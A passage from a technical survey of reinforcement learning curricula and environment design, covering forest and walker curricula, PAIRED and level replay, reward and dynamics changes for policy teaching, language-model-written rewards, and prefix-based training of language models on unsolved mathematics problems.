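The full sequence and direct training used the same number of steps, so the first two rows are a fair comparison. The result in the last row may be due to the step from E5 to E6 being too large without earlier practice, or to that agent having the least training. The easiest three forests were unnecessary for final success, since the agent that started with E4 did just as well.

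Both failed agents had an average return of 0, which would be consistent with learning to stay on the road, where an agent incurs no penalty and encounters no fire. If so, they were stuck in a safe local optimum, much like the robot that stands still to avoid penalties.

Progress stopped for a while each time the agent entered a new forest, and these plateaus were longer in the shorter sequences. Liu and David attribute the plateaus to the time the agent needs to adapt. Their set-up probably contributed too, because it reset the agent to fully random exploration at every transition.

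They also trained agents on 30 random sequences of six forests. With 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps per forest, average success was 10%, 47% and 63%. Sorting the same sequences by difficulty gave 13%, 43% and 63%, while the designed curriculum reached 100% at all three step counts. The percentages match whole numbers of successful agents out of 30, so sorting changed the count at 50,000 steps from 14 to 13. The choice of forests mattered much more than sorting them by difficulty.

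One reason may be that the difficulty measure was imperfect. E3 had only three burning tiles and a moderate score of 0.48, yet an agent trained on it alone failed to collect positive reward. The measure counts routes through the forest but doesn't account for how hard they are to find by trial and error.

### Adding model-written rewards to a curriculum

When a project uses both a curriculum and extra rewards, it is often unclear which of them helped. *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) compares the same curriculum rule with and without extra rewards. The agents controlled traffic lights at 16 junctions in a simulation of Hangzhou, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the traffic scenarios. Difficulty rose after sustained high returns and fell after low ones. In one version, the language model also set the weights of an extra reward based on aspects of traffic such as delays and queues.

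| Training | Average return | Standard deviation over four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive curriculum | 157.04 | 3.07 |
| Adaptive curriculum with model-written rewards | 158.87 | 1.20 |
| Freer curriculum, no model-written rewards | 160.23 | 4.73 |

The extra rewards raised the average return by about 1% and made the results more consistent. With four runs each, the difference in returns was not statistically significant (p = 0.476), and Wu estimates that detecting it reliably would take at least 12 runs.

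The study also does not fully separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the reward. The version with extra rewards also had a temporary penalty that pulled the policy towards actions the language model suggested, and this penalty alone could have produced the improvement. The curriculum rule was the same across versions, but it reacted to each agent's returns, so the agents did not see the same sequence of traffic. The returns come from the training logs, so an agent in lighter traffic could score higher without being better. Because every version had a curriculum, the study cannot show how much the curriculum contributed.

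### Forgetting, bad habits and dead ends

An agent can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. In the pole experiments, Selfridge and colleagues made the push stronger in one direction, roughly as if the track were tilted. A program that had mastered one tilt failed on the other, but it could handle both after several rounds of alternating training. Later methods also return to earlier material. The reverse curriculum takes a third of its starts from earlier stages, and Liu and Chen regularly send the agent back to the beginning of a path, where it moves quickly through whatever it still remembers.

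The choice of starts can also cause bad habits. In one of the mazes, Florensa and colleagues found that agents trained from uniformly sampled starts sometimes learned to approach the goal from one side only, because their first few successes had all come from that side. The policy then moved in the same direction everywhere. A reverse curriculum reduces this risk but does not remove it. Chiu, Lee and colleagues warn in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* (2021) that an unrepresentative set of starts can make the policy overfit to them or slow the curriculum's spread outwards from the goal. They train several policy-critic pairs in parallel and regularly exchange the critics between pairs.

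A more basic problem arises when the obvious sequence from easy to hard does not lead to the target. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) studies this with a simulated two-legged walker on terrain with gaps, stumps and rough ground. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. When trained directly on hard terrain, it learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. Its best scores in five attempts on each type of terrain were 17.9 on gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on stumps, while success required 230.

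POET keeps up to 20 terrains at once, each with its own agent. It creates new terrains by randomly changing ones whose agents do well, discards new terrains that are too easy or too hard, and favours those that differ most from earlier terrains. It periodically tests whether an agent from one terrain does better in another than the agent already there.

The researchers compared POET with a direct curriculum that began on flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles to the level of a chosen target. The curriculum had the same training budget that POET had spent on that target. It often solved the easiest group of targets but failed on the two harder groups.

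This comparison favours POET because all the targets were terrains it had already solved, which excluded any terrain where POET failed and the direct curriculum might have succeeded. POET also cannot aim for a particular terrain, so it is less useful to a designer whose original environment is fixed.

In one case from POET, an agent learned to move forward in a crouch on flat ground. A copy of it was moved to terrain with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright agent back to flat ground, where it eventually scored 349. The original agent, left on flat ground for 3,000 iterations, was still crouching and scored 309. Training on the harder terrain had helped the agent escape a local optimum on the easier one. A curriculum that only increases difficulty could not do this because it never returns to the easier task.

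Liu and Chen's method falls between one fixed sequence and POET's open-ended search. The designer specifies which changes make an environment harder, and the agent follows many paths through these changes at once. Training first spreads over random paths, then concentrates on environments where the agent seems to have most to gain. The walker agents solved 11% of 1,000 random terrains, compared with 4% for the best earlier method tested and 1% for training on random terrains. On 1,000 random mazes, agents trained in no particular order solved 95.0%, and the curriculum raised this to 99.4%.

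## Environments designed by a teacher

In most of the curricula above, a person decided which environments were easy and in what order the agent trained in them. A teacher, a person or program that chooses or builds the learner's training environments, can also treat these decisions as an optimisation problem. The problem's difficulty depends largely on whether the teacher already knows which policy the agent should learn.

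### One optimisation inside another

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, split the teacher's task into two nested problems. Let f be a change to the environment and π_f the policy that the agent learns in the changed environment. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces π_f. The outer problem is to

choose f to maximise J(π_f), measured in the original environment

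The outer score measures performance in the original environment, so a change does not score higher just because agents appear to do well in training. In the corridor, for example, a teacher who tests the trained agents in still air would reject the gust that blows on every step.

Park and colleagues define π_f as the exact optimum of the changed environment. Under this definition, the teacher is of little use, because a learner that always found the best policy could train in the original environment. The problem makes more sense if π_f is the policy the learning algorithm finds within its budget, which is how *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) defines it.

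Every candidate f requires a full training run. With six components and five options for each, there are 15,625 candidates, which would take one machine almost two years at an hour per run. Park and colleagues note that some robot policies take weeks to train. They also suggest designing f on one set of sample environments and testing it on another, since a search over many candidates can overfit the environments used for scoring.

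### When the teacher knows the policy

A teacher who knows the desired policy can skip the inner training and work out directly which changes make that policy optimal. The previously described construction around a coarse policy did this with an expert's help.

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) studies a teacher who can pay an agent but cannot control it, such as a firm that offers discounts to its customers. The teacher adds a payment Δ(s) to the agent's reward R(s) in each state s. Each payment must be between zero and a fixed maximum, and the expected discounted sum of the payments must stay within a budget.

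If the teacher wants one particular policy, it can find the incentives by solving a linear program, which computers do efficiently. Once the policy is fixed, the value of every action is linear in the incentives, so the conditions for the policy to be optimal are linear too.

The problem is much harder if the teacher knows only how much each outcome is worth to it and has to find the best policy it can induce within its budget. Zhang and Parkes prove that this is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. In their proof, the agent chooses whether to carry each of a series of items. Carrying an item reduces the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the teacher the item's value. The teacher has to compensate the agent for the weight, so deciding which items to include within the budget is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

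The teacher may not know the agent's own rewards either. Zhang and Parkes have the teacher guess a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour and offer payments that would work if the guess were right. If the agent responds differently than expected, the teacher can rule out that guess and often many others. The method needed few rounds in tests with up to 20 states and 5 actions. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) applies the same idea when the teacher wants one particular policy, and gives conditions under which the method converges in a logarithmic number of rounds.

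Sometimes a teacher knows only what the agent must not do. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022), the teacher forbids certain actions in certain states, then changes the rewards so that every nearly optimal policy avoids those actions. The new rewards must also stay close to the original ones and keep performance on the original task high.

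This is computationally harder than teaching one exact policy, because there may be exponentially many permitted policies and the teacher has to find one it can induce with small changes. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate the optimal solution within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state–action pairs. For 10,000 pairs, that square root is 100.

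The problem is easy if actions do not affect which state comes next, because the teacher can then treat each state separately. Suppose a forbidden action has a reward of 1, the best permitted action has a reward of 0.6, and the teacher wants the permitted action to be better by 0.1. Banihashem and colleagues measure the size of a modification by the square root of the summed squared changes in reward. By this measure, the smallest modification that works lowers the forbidden reward to 0.75 and raises the permitted one to 0.85. Its size is about 0.35, compared with 0.5 if the teacher changes only one of the rewards.

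### The cheapest change of rewards or dynamics

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares changing the reward with changing the dynamics. As in the tampering research mentioned earlier, the teacher is an attacker, who wants to force a target policy on an agent without attracting attention. The agent maximises its average reward per step in a task that never ends. The attacker must make the target policy's average reward exceed that of every other deterministic policy by a margin ε.

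Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the teacher only needs to compare the target policy with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, rather than with all |A|^|S| − 1 other policies. With 100 states and two actions, this means 100 comparisons instead of about 10³⁰.

Let ρ be the average reward of the target policy and ρ′ that of the neighbour that takes action a in state s. Let μ′(s) be the share of time the neighbour spends in s. The teacher can always make the target optimal by subtracting

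χ(s, a) = max(0, (ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ′(s))

from the reward for each unwanted action. The target has to overcome the neighbour's lead plus the margin, and the change must be larger if the neighbour rarely visits s. This solution leaves the rewards of the target policy unchanged. A cheaper one often exists if the teacher may change those rewards as well.

For example, suppose an agent earns 0.4 per step for sorting parcels and 0.5 for idling, and the teacher wants sorting to earn 0.1 more than idling. Here χ is 0.2, so the teacher could reduce the reward for idling by 0.2, to 0.3. If the teacher counts only the largest single change, it is better to lower the reward for idling and raise the reward for sorting by 0.1 each, because the largest change is then 0.1 instead of 0.2.

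A teacher who can change only where actions lead can make idling less rewarding by having it sometimes send the agent to a waiting room, which gives no reward and returns the agent after one step. If idling sends the agent there with probability q, it earns 0.5/(1 + q) per step on average, so q must be at least 2/3. Even at q = 1, idling still earns 0.25, so no change of dynamics can create a margin above 0.15. If the waiting room also gave a reward of 0.5, no margin would be possible, because idling would earn 0.5 wherever it led.

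Changing the dynamics therefore works only if there is a sufficiently bad state to send the agent to. Rakhsha and colleagues' general construction redirects unwanted actions towards the state with the lowest value under the target policy. They prove that this works if the expected future value under the target policy exceeds the value of that state by a large enough amount relative to the margin.

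They also tested both kinds of change on a four-state chain in which the target policy always moves right. Changing the reward worked at every margin they tried, up to 1, but changing the dynamics failed at margins above 0.85. The table gives approximate computing times for this chain and a longer version.

| Change | Possible for every margin? | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, any action | Yes | 0.011 s | 0.83 s |
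| Rewards, unwanted actions only | Yes | 0.0003 s | 0.62 s |
| Dynamics, any action | No | 3.3 s | 157 s |
| Dynamics, unwanted actions only | No | 0.034 s | 1.2 s |

When the teacher can change the dynamics of any action, the optimisation problem is non-convex and therefore slow to solve, because the changes also affect how often the agent visits each state. The problem is convex if the teacher changes only the transitions for actions the target policy doesn't take.

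Restricting the change to unwanted actions also helps when the agent is still learning, because the teacher then intervenes only when the agent makes a mistake. The average size of the change per step therefore falls towards zero as mistakes become rare. A larger margin ε requires a larger change at each intervention but can require fewer interventions, because the bound on the number of mistakes is proportional to 1/ε. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) extends the work to attackers who can change both rewards and dynamics.

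These results favour changing the reward, but they assume an agent that either plans with a known model or explores well enough for its average regret to vanish, and the hovering agent does neither. In the corridor with its 30-step limit, walking to the star is already better than hovering. A teacher who only had to make walking the better policy would therefore change nothing, and the agent would keep hovering.

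### When the teacher does not know the policy

A teacher who doesn't know the best policy can still look for environments where the agent has room to improve. One approach is to train a second program to build environments where the agent does badly, but this program can succeed by making the task impossible.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method called PAIRED, which avoids this by maximising the agent's regret instead. PAIRED has three players:

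- The **protagonist** is the agent that the designer wants to train.
- The **antagonist** is a second agent that attempts the same environments. Its return stands in for the best achievable one.
- The **environment designer** builds the environments, or levels. It receives the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's as its reward.

Suppose the designer can build three corridors. In the first, a wall blocks the star and both agents earn 0. In the second, both reach the star and earn 0.9. In the third, the antagonist earns 0.9 while the protagonist hovers and earns 0.5. A designer that minimised the protagonist's return would choose the blocked corridor. PAIRED's designer chooses the third, where the antagonist earns 0.4 more than the protagonist. Once the protagonist solves this corridor, the designer must find a harder one that the antagonist can still solve, which produces a curriculum.

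If the protagonist and the opposing pair reach a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist is guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case regret that any policy could achieve across all the levels the designer can build.

Learning algorithms may not reach such an equilibrium. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED perform comparably to newer methods by rewarding the designer and both agents for more varied behaviour and by letting agents imitate one another. The tests covered car racing, mazes and a two-legged walker.

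Even at equilibrium, the agent may be unable to learn anything from the levels with the highest regret. Suppose two levels look identical, but a treasure is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent gets one attempt. The best policy for each level alone earns 1, but any single policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. A designer that maximises regret may keep producing these two levels even though more training on them cannot help the agent. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which a mismatch between regret and what an agent can learn made training stagnate.

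The guarantee also covers a family of levels, while a designer usually cares about one original environment. In that environment, a policy with low worst-case regret may be more cautious than a policy trained only there.

### Replaying and editing levels

Later methods replaced the trained designer with a search. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores each by its estimated regret, and stores those with the highest scores. It then trains the agent mainly on stored levels, favouring those with high scores and those it has not used recently. ACCEL also makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, so that difficult levels can develop from simple ones.

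Neither method has access to the best achievable return, so both estimate regret from the agent's experience. One common score, MaxMC, is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level minus the critic's value estimate, averaged over the steps of an episode. Another, positive value loss, averages the advantage estimates after replacing negative ones with zero, so it is high when the agent does better than the critic predicted.

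Rutherford and colleagues tested these scores in a simulation where a robot steers to a goal using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels on which a trained agent's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with how much the agent could learn from a level, and it correlated slightly with the agent's success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with how much the agent could learn, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly.

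On a solvable level with a success-or-failure outcome, regret falls as the success rate rises, so a score that rises with the success rate is, if anything, an inverse measure of regret.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic causes the problem, because it cannot estimate values accurately when the robot sees only part of its surroundings. For example, if the agent always earns 0.9 on a level but the critic predicts 0.6, MaxMC gives this mastered level a score of 0.3. If the agent has never solved a level and the critic predicts 0.1, the score is −0.1, although the regret may be as high as 0.9.

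Regret worked well when the researchers could calculate it. They scored levels they knew to be solvable by one minus the success rate, and the resulting agents were among the best. Without the check for solvability, the same method did badly because impossible levels scored highest. This supports the theory behind PAIRED, but a teacher often has no way to check which levels are solvable.

Their own method selects levels by p(1 − p), the measure of intermediate difficulty from the previous section, and it outperformed PLR and the other methods tested in all four domains. In the single-robot version of the navigation task, all methods had similar average success, but they differed when the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels and compared the agents only on the levels where each did worst. The method needs extra episodes to measure success rates, and it currently applies only to deterministic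 tasks that end in success or failure.

### Learned worlds and ordered levels

Level replay normally requires a simulator that can generate new levels. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next image, the reward and whether the episode ends. For each of seven video games, they trained the model on a million recorded steps from 200 levels. They then trained the agent entirely inside the model and tested it on levels that were new to both.

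A training environment here consists of a recorded starting image and an episode length. Half the time, the program picks both at random. Otherwise it replays a stored combination that gave better results than the critic predicted. With replay, the average return was 16% to 41% higher than with random choices in the same world model, depending on the game. It was also at least 17% higher than with the best method that learned directly from the recordings.

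The comparison with random choices isolates the effect of selecting environments well, but it uses only three runs per game. The score is closely related to positive value loss, so apparently a score can be useful without measuring regret accurately. The method also requires a lot of computation, since each run took about four days on one graphics processor. Errors in the world model also change the dynamics, so the agent can learn behaviour that works only in the model.

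Liu and Chen's curriculum follows many paths from easy to hard environments. On ten difficult hand-made mazes, their method solved 98% of the tests on average, compared with about 80% each for PLR and ACCEL. Training in the maze experiments stayed on random paths throughout and did not use the method's second stage, which chooses promising environments by positive value loss. The improvement therefore came from following the easy-to-hard ordering, not from estimating regret.

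The estimate did help with the two-legged walker, where the second stage began after 8,000 of 20,000 updates. Agents that stayed on random paths improved quickly and then levelled off. Agents that used the estimate from the beginning improved more slowly but eventually overtook them, and agents that combined the two did best. However, someone has to supply the ordering, while PAIRED and PLR need only a way to generate levels.

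### What happens when one component goes back to normal

All these teachers vary levels within an environment that people have already made suitable for learning. Park and colleagues call this preparation "environment shaping", which includes shaping the rewards, observations and actions. They measured how much it matters on three simulated robot tasks. A robot hand (AllegroHand) must turn an object to a target orientation, a humanoid must run, and a four-legged robot (Anymal) must follow speed and direction commands.

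They started from each task's standard design and replaced one component at a time with a version that needs little engineering:

- **Reward:** only the task's real objective.
- **Actions:** the policy's outputs go directly to the motors as torques.
- **Observations:** the complete raw state of the simulator.
- **Termination:** episodes end only at a time limit, and not when the robot falls or drops the object.
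- **Starting and goal states:** a single fixed state instead of a varied set.

They then tested all the policies in an environment without any of the preparation. Higher scores are better, but scores are not comparable between robots.

| Training environment | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
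| Raw observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal state | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |

Other components sometimes mattered more than the shaped reward. For the humanoid, removing the shaped reward reduced the score by 31%, while removing early termination reduced it by 91%. The standard design's only change to the humanoid's actions is to scale its joint torques, and removing that scaling reduced the score by 99%. For the hand, training failed completely without early termination or varied starting states, even with the shaped reward.

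Some of the preparation was useless or harmful. Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improved training in all three tasks, but Anymal did slightly better without it. Anymal also did better from a single starting state. The hand's score more than tripled with a single goal, perhaps because the agent could specialise in the goal used for testing. Anymal did far worse with the same change.

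The figures do not measure each component's individual value, because the components were tuned together and removing one can make another unsuitable. For example, a shaped reward may rely on early termination to stop the agent from collecting reward after a fall.

### Tuning one component at a time

This dependence makes it risky to improve components separately. Park and colleagues tried a simple search that could switch any component between its raw and standard versions. It made the best available switch to one component, then another, until no single switch improved the trained policy.

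A good design was always available, since the search could choose the standard version of every component. But each task had several local optima where the search could get stuck. Moving from one to another would have required changing at least two components at once, and in some cases four.

The two-gait robot showed the same problem on a small scale, since the support and the fast gait were useful only together. Six components with two versions each give only 64 combinations, so a teacher could try them all here. This becomes impractical when each component can be any computer program.

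### Language models as teachers

Eureka, a 2023 method, searches over programs for one component, the reward. A language model writes several reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using the results. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

Park and colleagues asked whether the same method could design other components. For the Anymal task, they used GPT-4 to write 16 candidates in each of five rounds and kept the human design for everything else. A score of 1 would mean the robot followed its commands perfectly.

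| Components designed by GPT-4 | Score | Human design |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| Observations | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| Actions | 0.982 | 0.973 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 | 0.973 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 | 0.973 |
| Reward, observations and actions | no working program | 0.973 |

GPT-4 roughly matched the human design when it designed a single component. It did much worse when it had to design two together, although it had designed each successfully with the other components already in place. The single-component results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could prepare a new task from the beginning. But the joint search had to explore far more possibilities with the same 80 candidates, so more candidates might have helped. The test also covered only one robot and one language model.

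One way around the problem is to design the components in sequence. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, has a language model write a reward, trains a policy on it, and then uses that policy to decide how widely to vary physical properties such as friction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results on a real four-legged robot. The robot did not walk when its policy was trained without varied physics, using a reward that Eureka had written without a safety instruction. DrEureka's reward alone produced a speed of 1.21 metres per second. With varied physics as well, the best policy reached 1.83, compared with 1.32 for a human design.

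Newer models can also design the reward and the observations together. Jaswal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both for three grid-world tasks and two robot tasks. The system trained agents on 30 candidate designs per task, one after another, and showed the model earlier successes and failures before each new attempt. The researchers then retrained agents on the best design with ten random seeds.

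The joint designs succeeded in 99%, 99% and 85% of episodes on the grid tasks, in order of difficulty. They succeeded in 48% when a four-legged robot had to keep its balance while being pushed, and 45% when a robot arm had to follow a moving target. When the same search covered only rewards, the designs succeeded in 19% and 1% of episodes on the two harder grid tasks, where the standard observations did not show how objects were related. Designing only the observations gave 0% on the robot arm, because the sparse reward gave the agent too little to learn from.

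Feedback made a large difference. When the model wrote 30 designs independently, they averaged 2.1% success on the medium grid task and 0.8% on the hardest. The best of them did much worse than the design that the search with feedback found.

However, joint design was not always better. On the robot arm, designing the reward alone achieved 70%, compared with 45% for joint design. Jaswal and colleagues attribute the gap to unnecessarily complex observations. The search was also unreliable on the hardest grid task. Two of five separate searches found designs with success rates of 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

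A teacher solving the outer problem can also overestimate a design. In the robot arm search, the best joint design succeeded 67% of the time over three training runs, but only 45% over ten new runs. A search that tests many designs on a few runs each tends to select one that was lucky, so the teacher should repeat training with the selected design before trusting its score.

These results are a clear advance on the joint tests with GPT-4, but they do not replicate those tests, because the tasks were different and the model did not design the actions. GPT-4 had produced no working program for a combination that included the actions.

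Other recent systems let models change still more of the training process. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes ENPIRE, in which people help set up resets and safety checks. Coding agents then study a real robot's attempts and rewrite its policy or training code. *RLAnything* (2026) improves the policy and the reward model together while automatically adjusting task difficulty.

Reward search still requires training a policy for each candidate, even with a more capable model. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a version of Eureka that uses GPT-6 Astra. The model builds the task environment itself, but the observations, actions, resets and termination rules stay fixed while it searches for a reward. To match the training budget of the other methods, it tries four rewards, two in each of two rounds, compared with 80 in the GPT-4 tests.

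## A test case in language models that never solve the problem

Language models are a demanding test of these remedies. A model may fail every attempt at a hard mathematics problem, in which case it learns nothing from that problem under the usual training method, however long it trains.

### Why a group of failures gives no signal

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe text generation as an MDP in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The transition rule adds this token to the end of the text. In mathematics training, a verifier program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each problem is a starting state, so the choice of training problems determines the distribution of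 starting states.

In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes n answers to the same problem. In its simplest form, the advantage of each answer is its reward r minus the group's average r̄, and the update is proportional to

(r₁ − r̄)ψ₁ + (r₂ − r̄)ψ₂ + … + (rₙ − r̄)ψₙ

where ψᵢ is the direction that makes answer i more likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 7/8 and the others have −1/8 each. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and so is the update.

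The exact gradient was almost zero in the long chain from the first section, but here the estimated gradient is exactly zero unless at least one attempt in the group succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one success. With p = 0.1% and n = 8, that chance is 0.8%, so the model needs about 1,000 attempts for one useful update.

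Such problems are common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, gave a model with 4 billion parameters 32 attempts at each problem in a large training collection, and it solved fewer than half of the problems. When they tried to make its choice of tokens more varied during training, it solved no more of the hard problems than with ordinary training, and its output became increasingly random. Rewarding the model for at least one success in several attempts made the results worse.

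### What each remedy changes

A designer can change the reward by giving partial credit, change the starting state by letting the model start from part of a solution, or change the distribution of tasks by adding easier or reworded problems. None of these changes the transition rule, because each new token is still added to the end of the text. The designer can also fine-tune the model on solutions before reinforcement learning, which changes the initial policy but not the MDP.

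### Path finding in star graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, compared giving partial credit with using easier problems. In their task, a graph has several separate branches extending from a centre. The model reads a list of the connections and has to write the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. The hard graphs have ten branches of ten nodes each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, never solved one. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so this model apparently couldn't reliably follow a branch.

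The researchers tried ordinary training, two methods with step-level rewards, and a method that encourages varied answers. All four worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time, but their success rate stayed at zero on the hard graphs.

The step-level methods estimate how much each reasoning step raises the chance of success. A model completes the answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, and the difference in success rates is the reward for the step. One method, VinePPO, uses the learner for these completions. If the learner never succeeds, both rates are zero, so every step gets a reward of zero.

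The other method, Progress Rewards, uses a separate helper model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helpers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. The step rewards were now non-zero about 50% and 60% of the time, but the learner still never solved a hard graph. Its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the learner. The helpers may also have been too strong, because the researchers used the best of four attempts. This could raise a success rate of 65% to as much as 1 − 0.35⁴ = 98.5%, and if a helper succeeds from almost any state, its success doesn't show whether a step was good or bad. But the frequent non-zero rewards suggest that the helpers' success varied.

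These step rewards are differences in potential, where the potential is the helper's success rate. They would therefore give no new guidance to a learner that counted all later rewards. Progress Rewards avoids this by crediting each step with only its own reward, but this makes the learner more sensitive to errors in the potential.

Easier graphs succeeded where step rewards had failed. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, ordinary training with the original reward solved the hard task. Two other kinds of easy graph did not help:

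- With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering.
- With five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer directly in the list of connections.

In both cases, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, the average for a model that solves all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones. Mixing all three easy kinds with the hard graphs worked, so the designer did not need to know in advance which kind was useful.

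The weaker helper had trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, yet it solved 65% of the hard ones. A model trained only on easier graphs can therefore solve most of the hard ones, and a designer who had such a helper would have little need for its step rewards.

The study covers one small model and one task. It also tested only step rewards that depend on successful completions. A reward for each correct connection in the path might have worked, since it would distinguish between wrong answers directly.

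### Easy mathematics problems that get in the way

Qu and colleagues found that easy problems could slow down learning on hard ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Some versions of the training added easy problems, which the model initially solved about 30% of the time. Some added copies of the hard problems that included the opening part of a written solution. The table gives success rates on the original hard problems, in per cent.

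| Training problems | Single attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Hard, with and without openings | 15.5 | 42.5 |
| The same and 256 easy | 14.3 | 38.9 |
| The same and about 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 |

The researchers attribute the harm to "ray interference", in which training concentrates on problems where the model already earns reward. The factor p(1 − p) from the section on curricula roughly measures the imbalance. It is 0.21 for a problem with a 30% success rate and 0.0057 for one with a 0.57% success rate, so the easier problem influences training about 37 times as strongly.

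This imbalance alone would be temporary, since the factor for an easy problem shrinks as the model masters it. The damage lasts because both problems share the same parameters, so an update that helps with the easy problem can make a correct approach to the hard one even rarer.

The hard problems also made up only about a fifth of the mixture with 1,000 easy ones, so the model had fewer chances to practise them. But dilution does not fully explain the result. In a smaller experiment, Qu and colleagues paired one hard problem with either a related or an unrelated easy problem of the same initial difficulty. The unrelated problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one, while the related problem did less harm. *POPE* is inconsistent about whether the related problem slightly sped up learning or slowed it.

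### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues chose each opening, or prefix, by testing several lengths of a written solution. They used the shortest prefix from which the untrained model succeeded at least once. If no tested prefix worked, they picked a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They instructed the model to continue from the prefix, and it learned only from the text it wrote.

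Prefixes resemble a reverse curriculum, but a table-based agent that always started near the goal would learn nothing about earlier states. Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to problems without prefixes to the way language models reason. A model often goes back over earlier steps, even those in the prefix, so it also practises in states close to those it can reach unaided. Once it can succeed from these states, it only has to reach one of them to solve the problem without a prefix.

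To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix. The model then solved more problems with prefixes but fewer without them. This supports their explanation, although the instruction may also have affected the model's reasoning in other ways.

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took prefixes from the model's own solutions. They chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution for each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on the 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals.

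The strongest alternative was to fine-tune the model on the same solutions before reinforcement learning. The PrefixRL method reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. Its final success rate on the original problems was more than 45 percentage points higher.

Setlur and colleagues also prove that adding prefixed problems does not change the goal. The proof assumes that the prefixes come from correct solutions, and that some policy available to the learner could produce those solutions and solve every problem. That policy would get the best possible score on both the prefixed and the original problems, so any policy that maximises the combined score must also be optimal on the originals. This parallels the earlier finding that changing the starting states is safer than changing the dynamics.

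For an idealised version of the algorithm, the number of updates needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts it took to find a solution. For a million attempts, the natural logarithm is about 14. Distribution mismatch adds little further training because the search for a solution has already been done.

In separate experiments, the model improved on the original problems even when it trained only on prefixed ones, though this took longer when all the prefixes were very long. The model was not just copying the prefixes. On one problem, about 90% of its answers at first used a theorem that appeared in many of the prefixes. During training, it gradually replaced this theorem with another that had appeared in under 2% of its answers. Its answers to the problem without a prefix changed in the same way.

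The researchers conclude that the transfer depends on parameters the model uses for both prefixed and original problems, not merely on joining a new opening to a familiar ending. Shared parameters can therefore explain both why prefixes help and why unrelated easy problems do harm.

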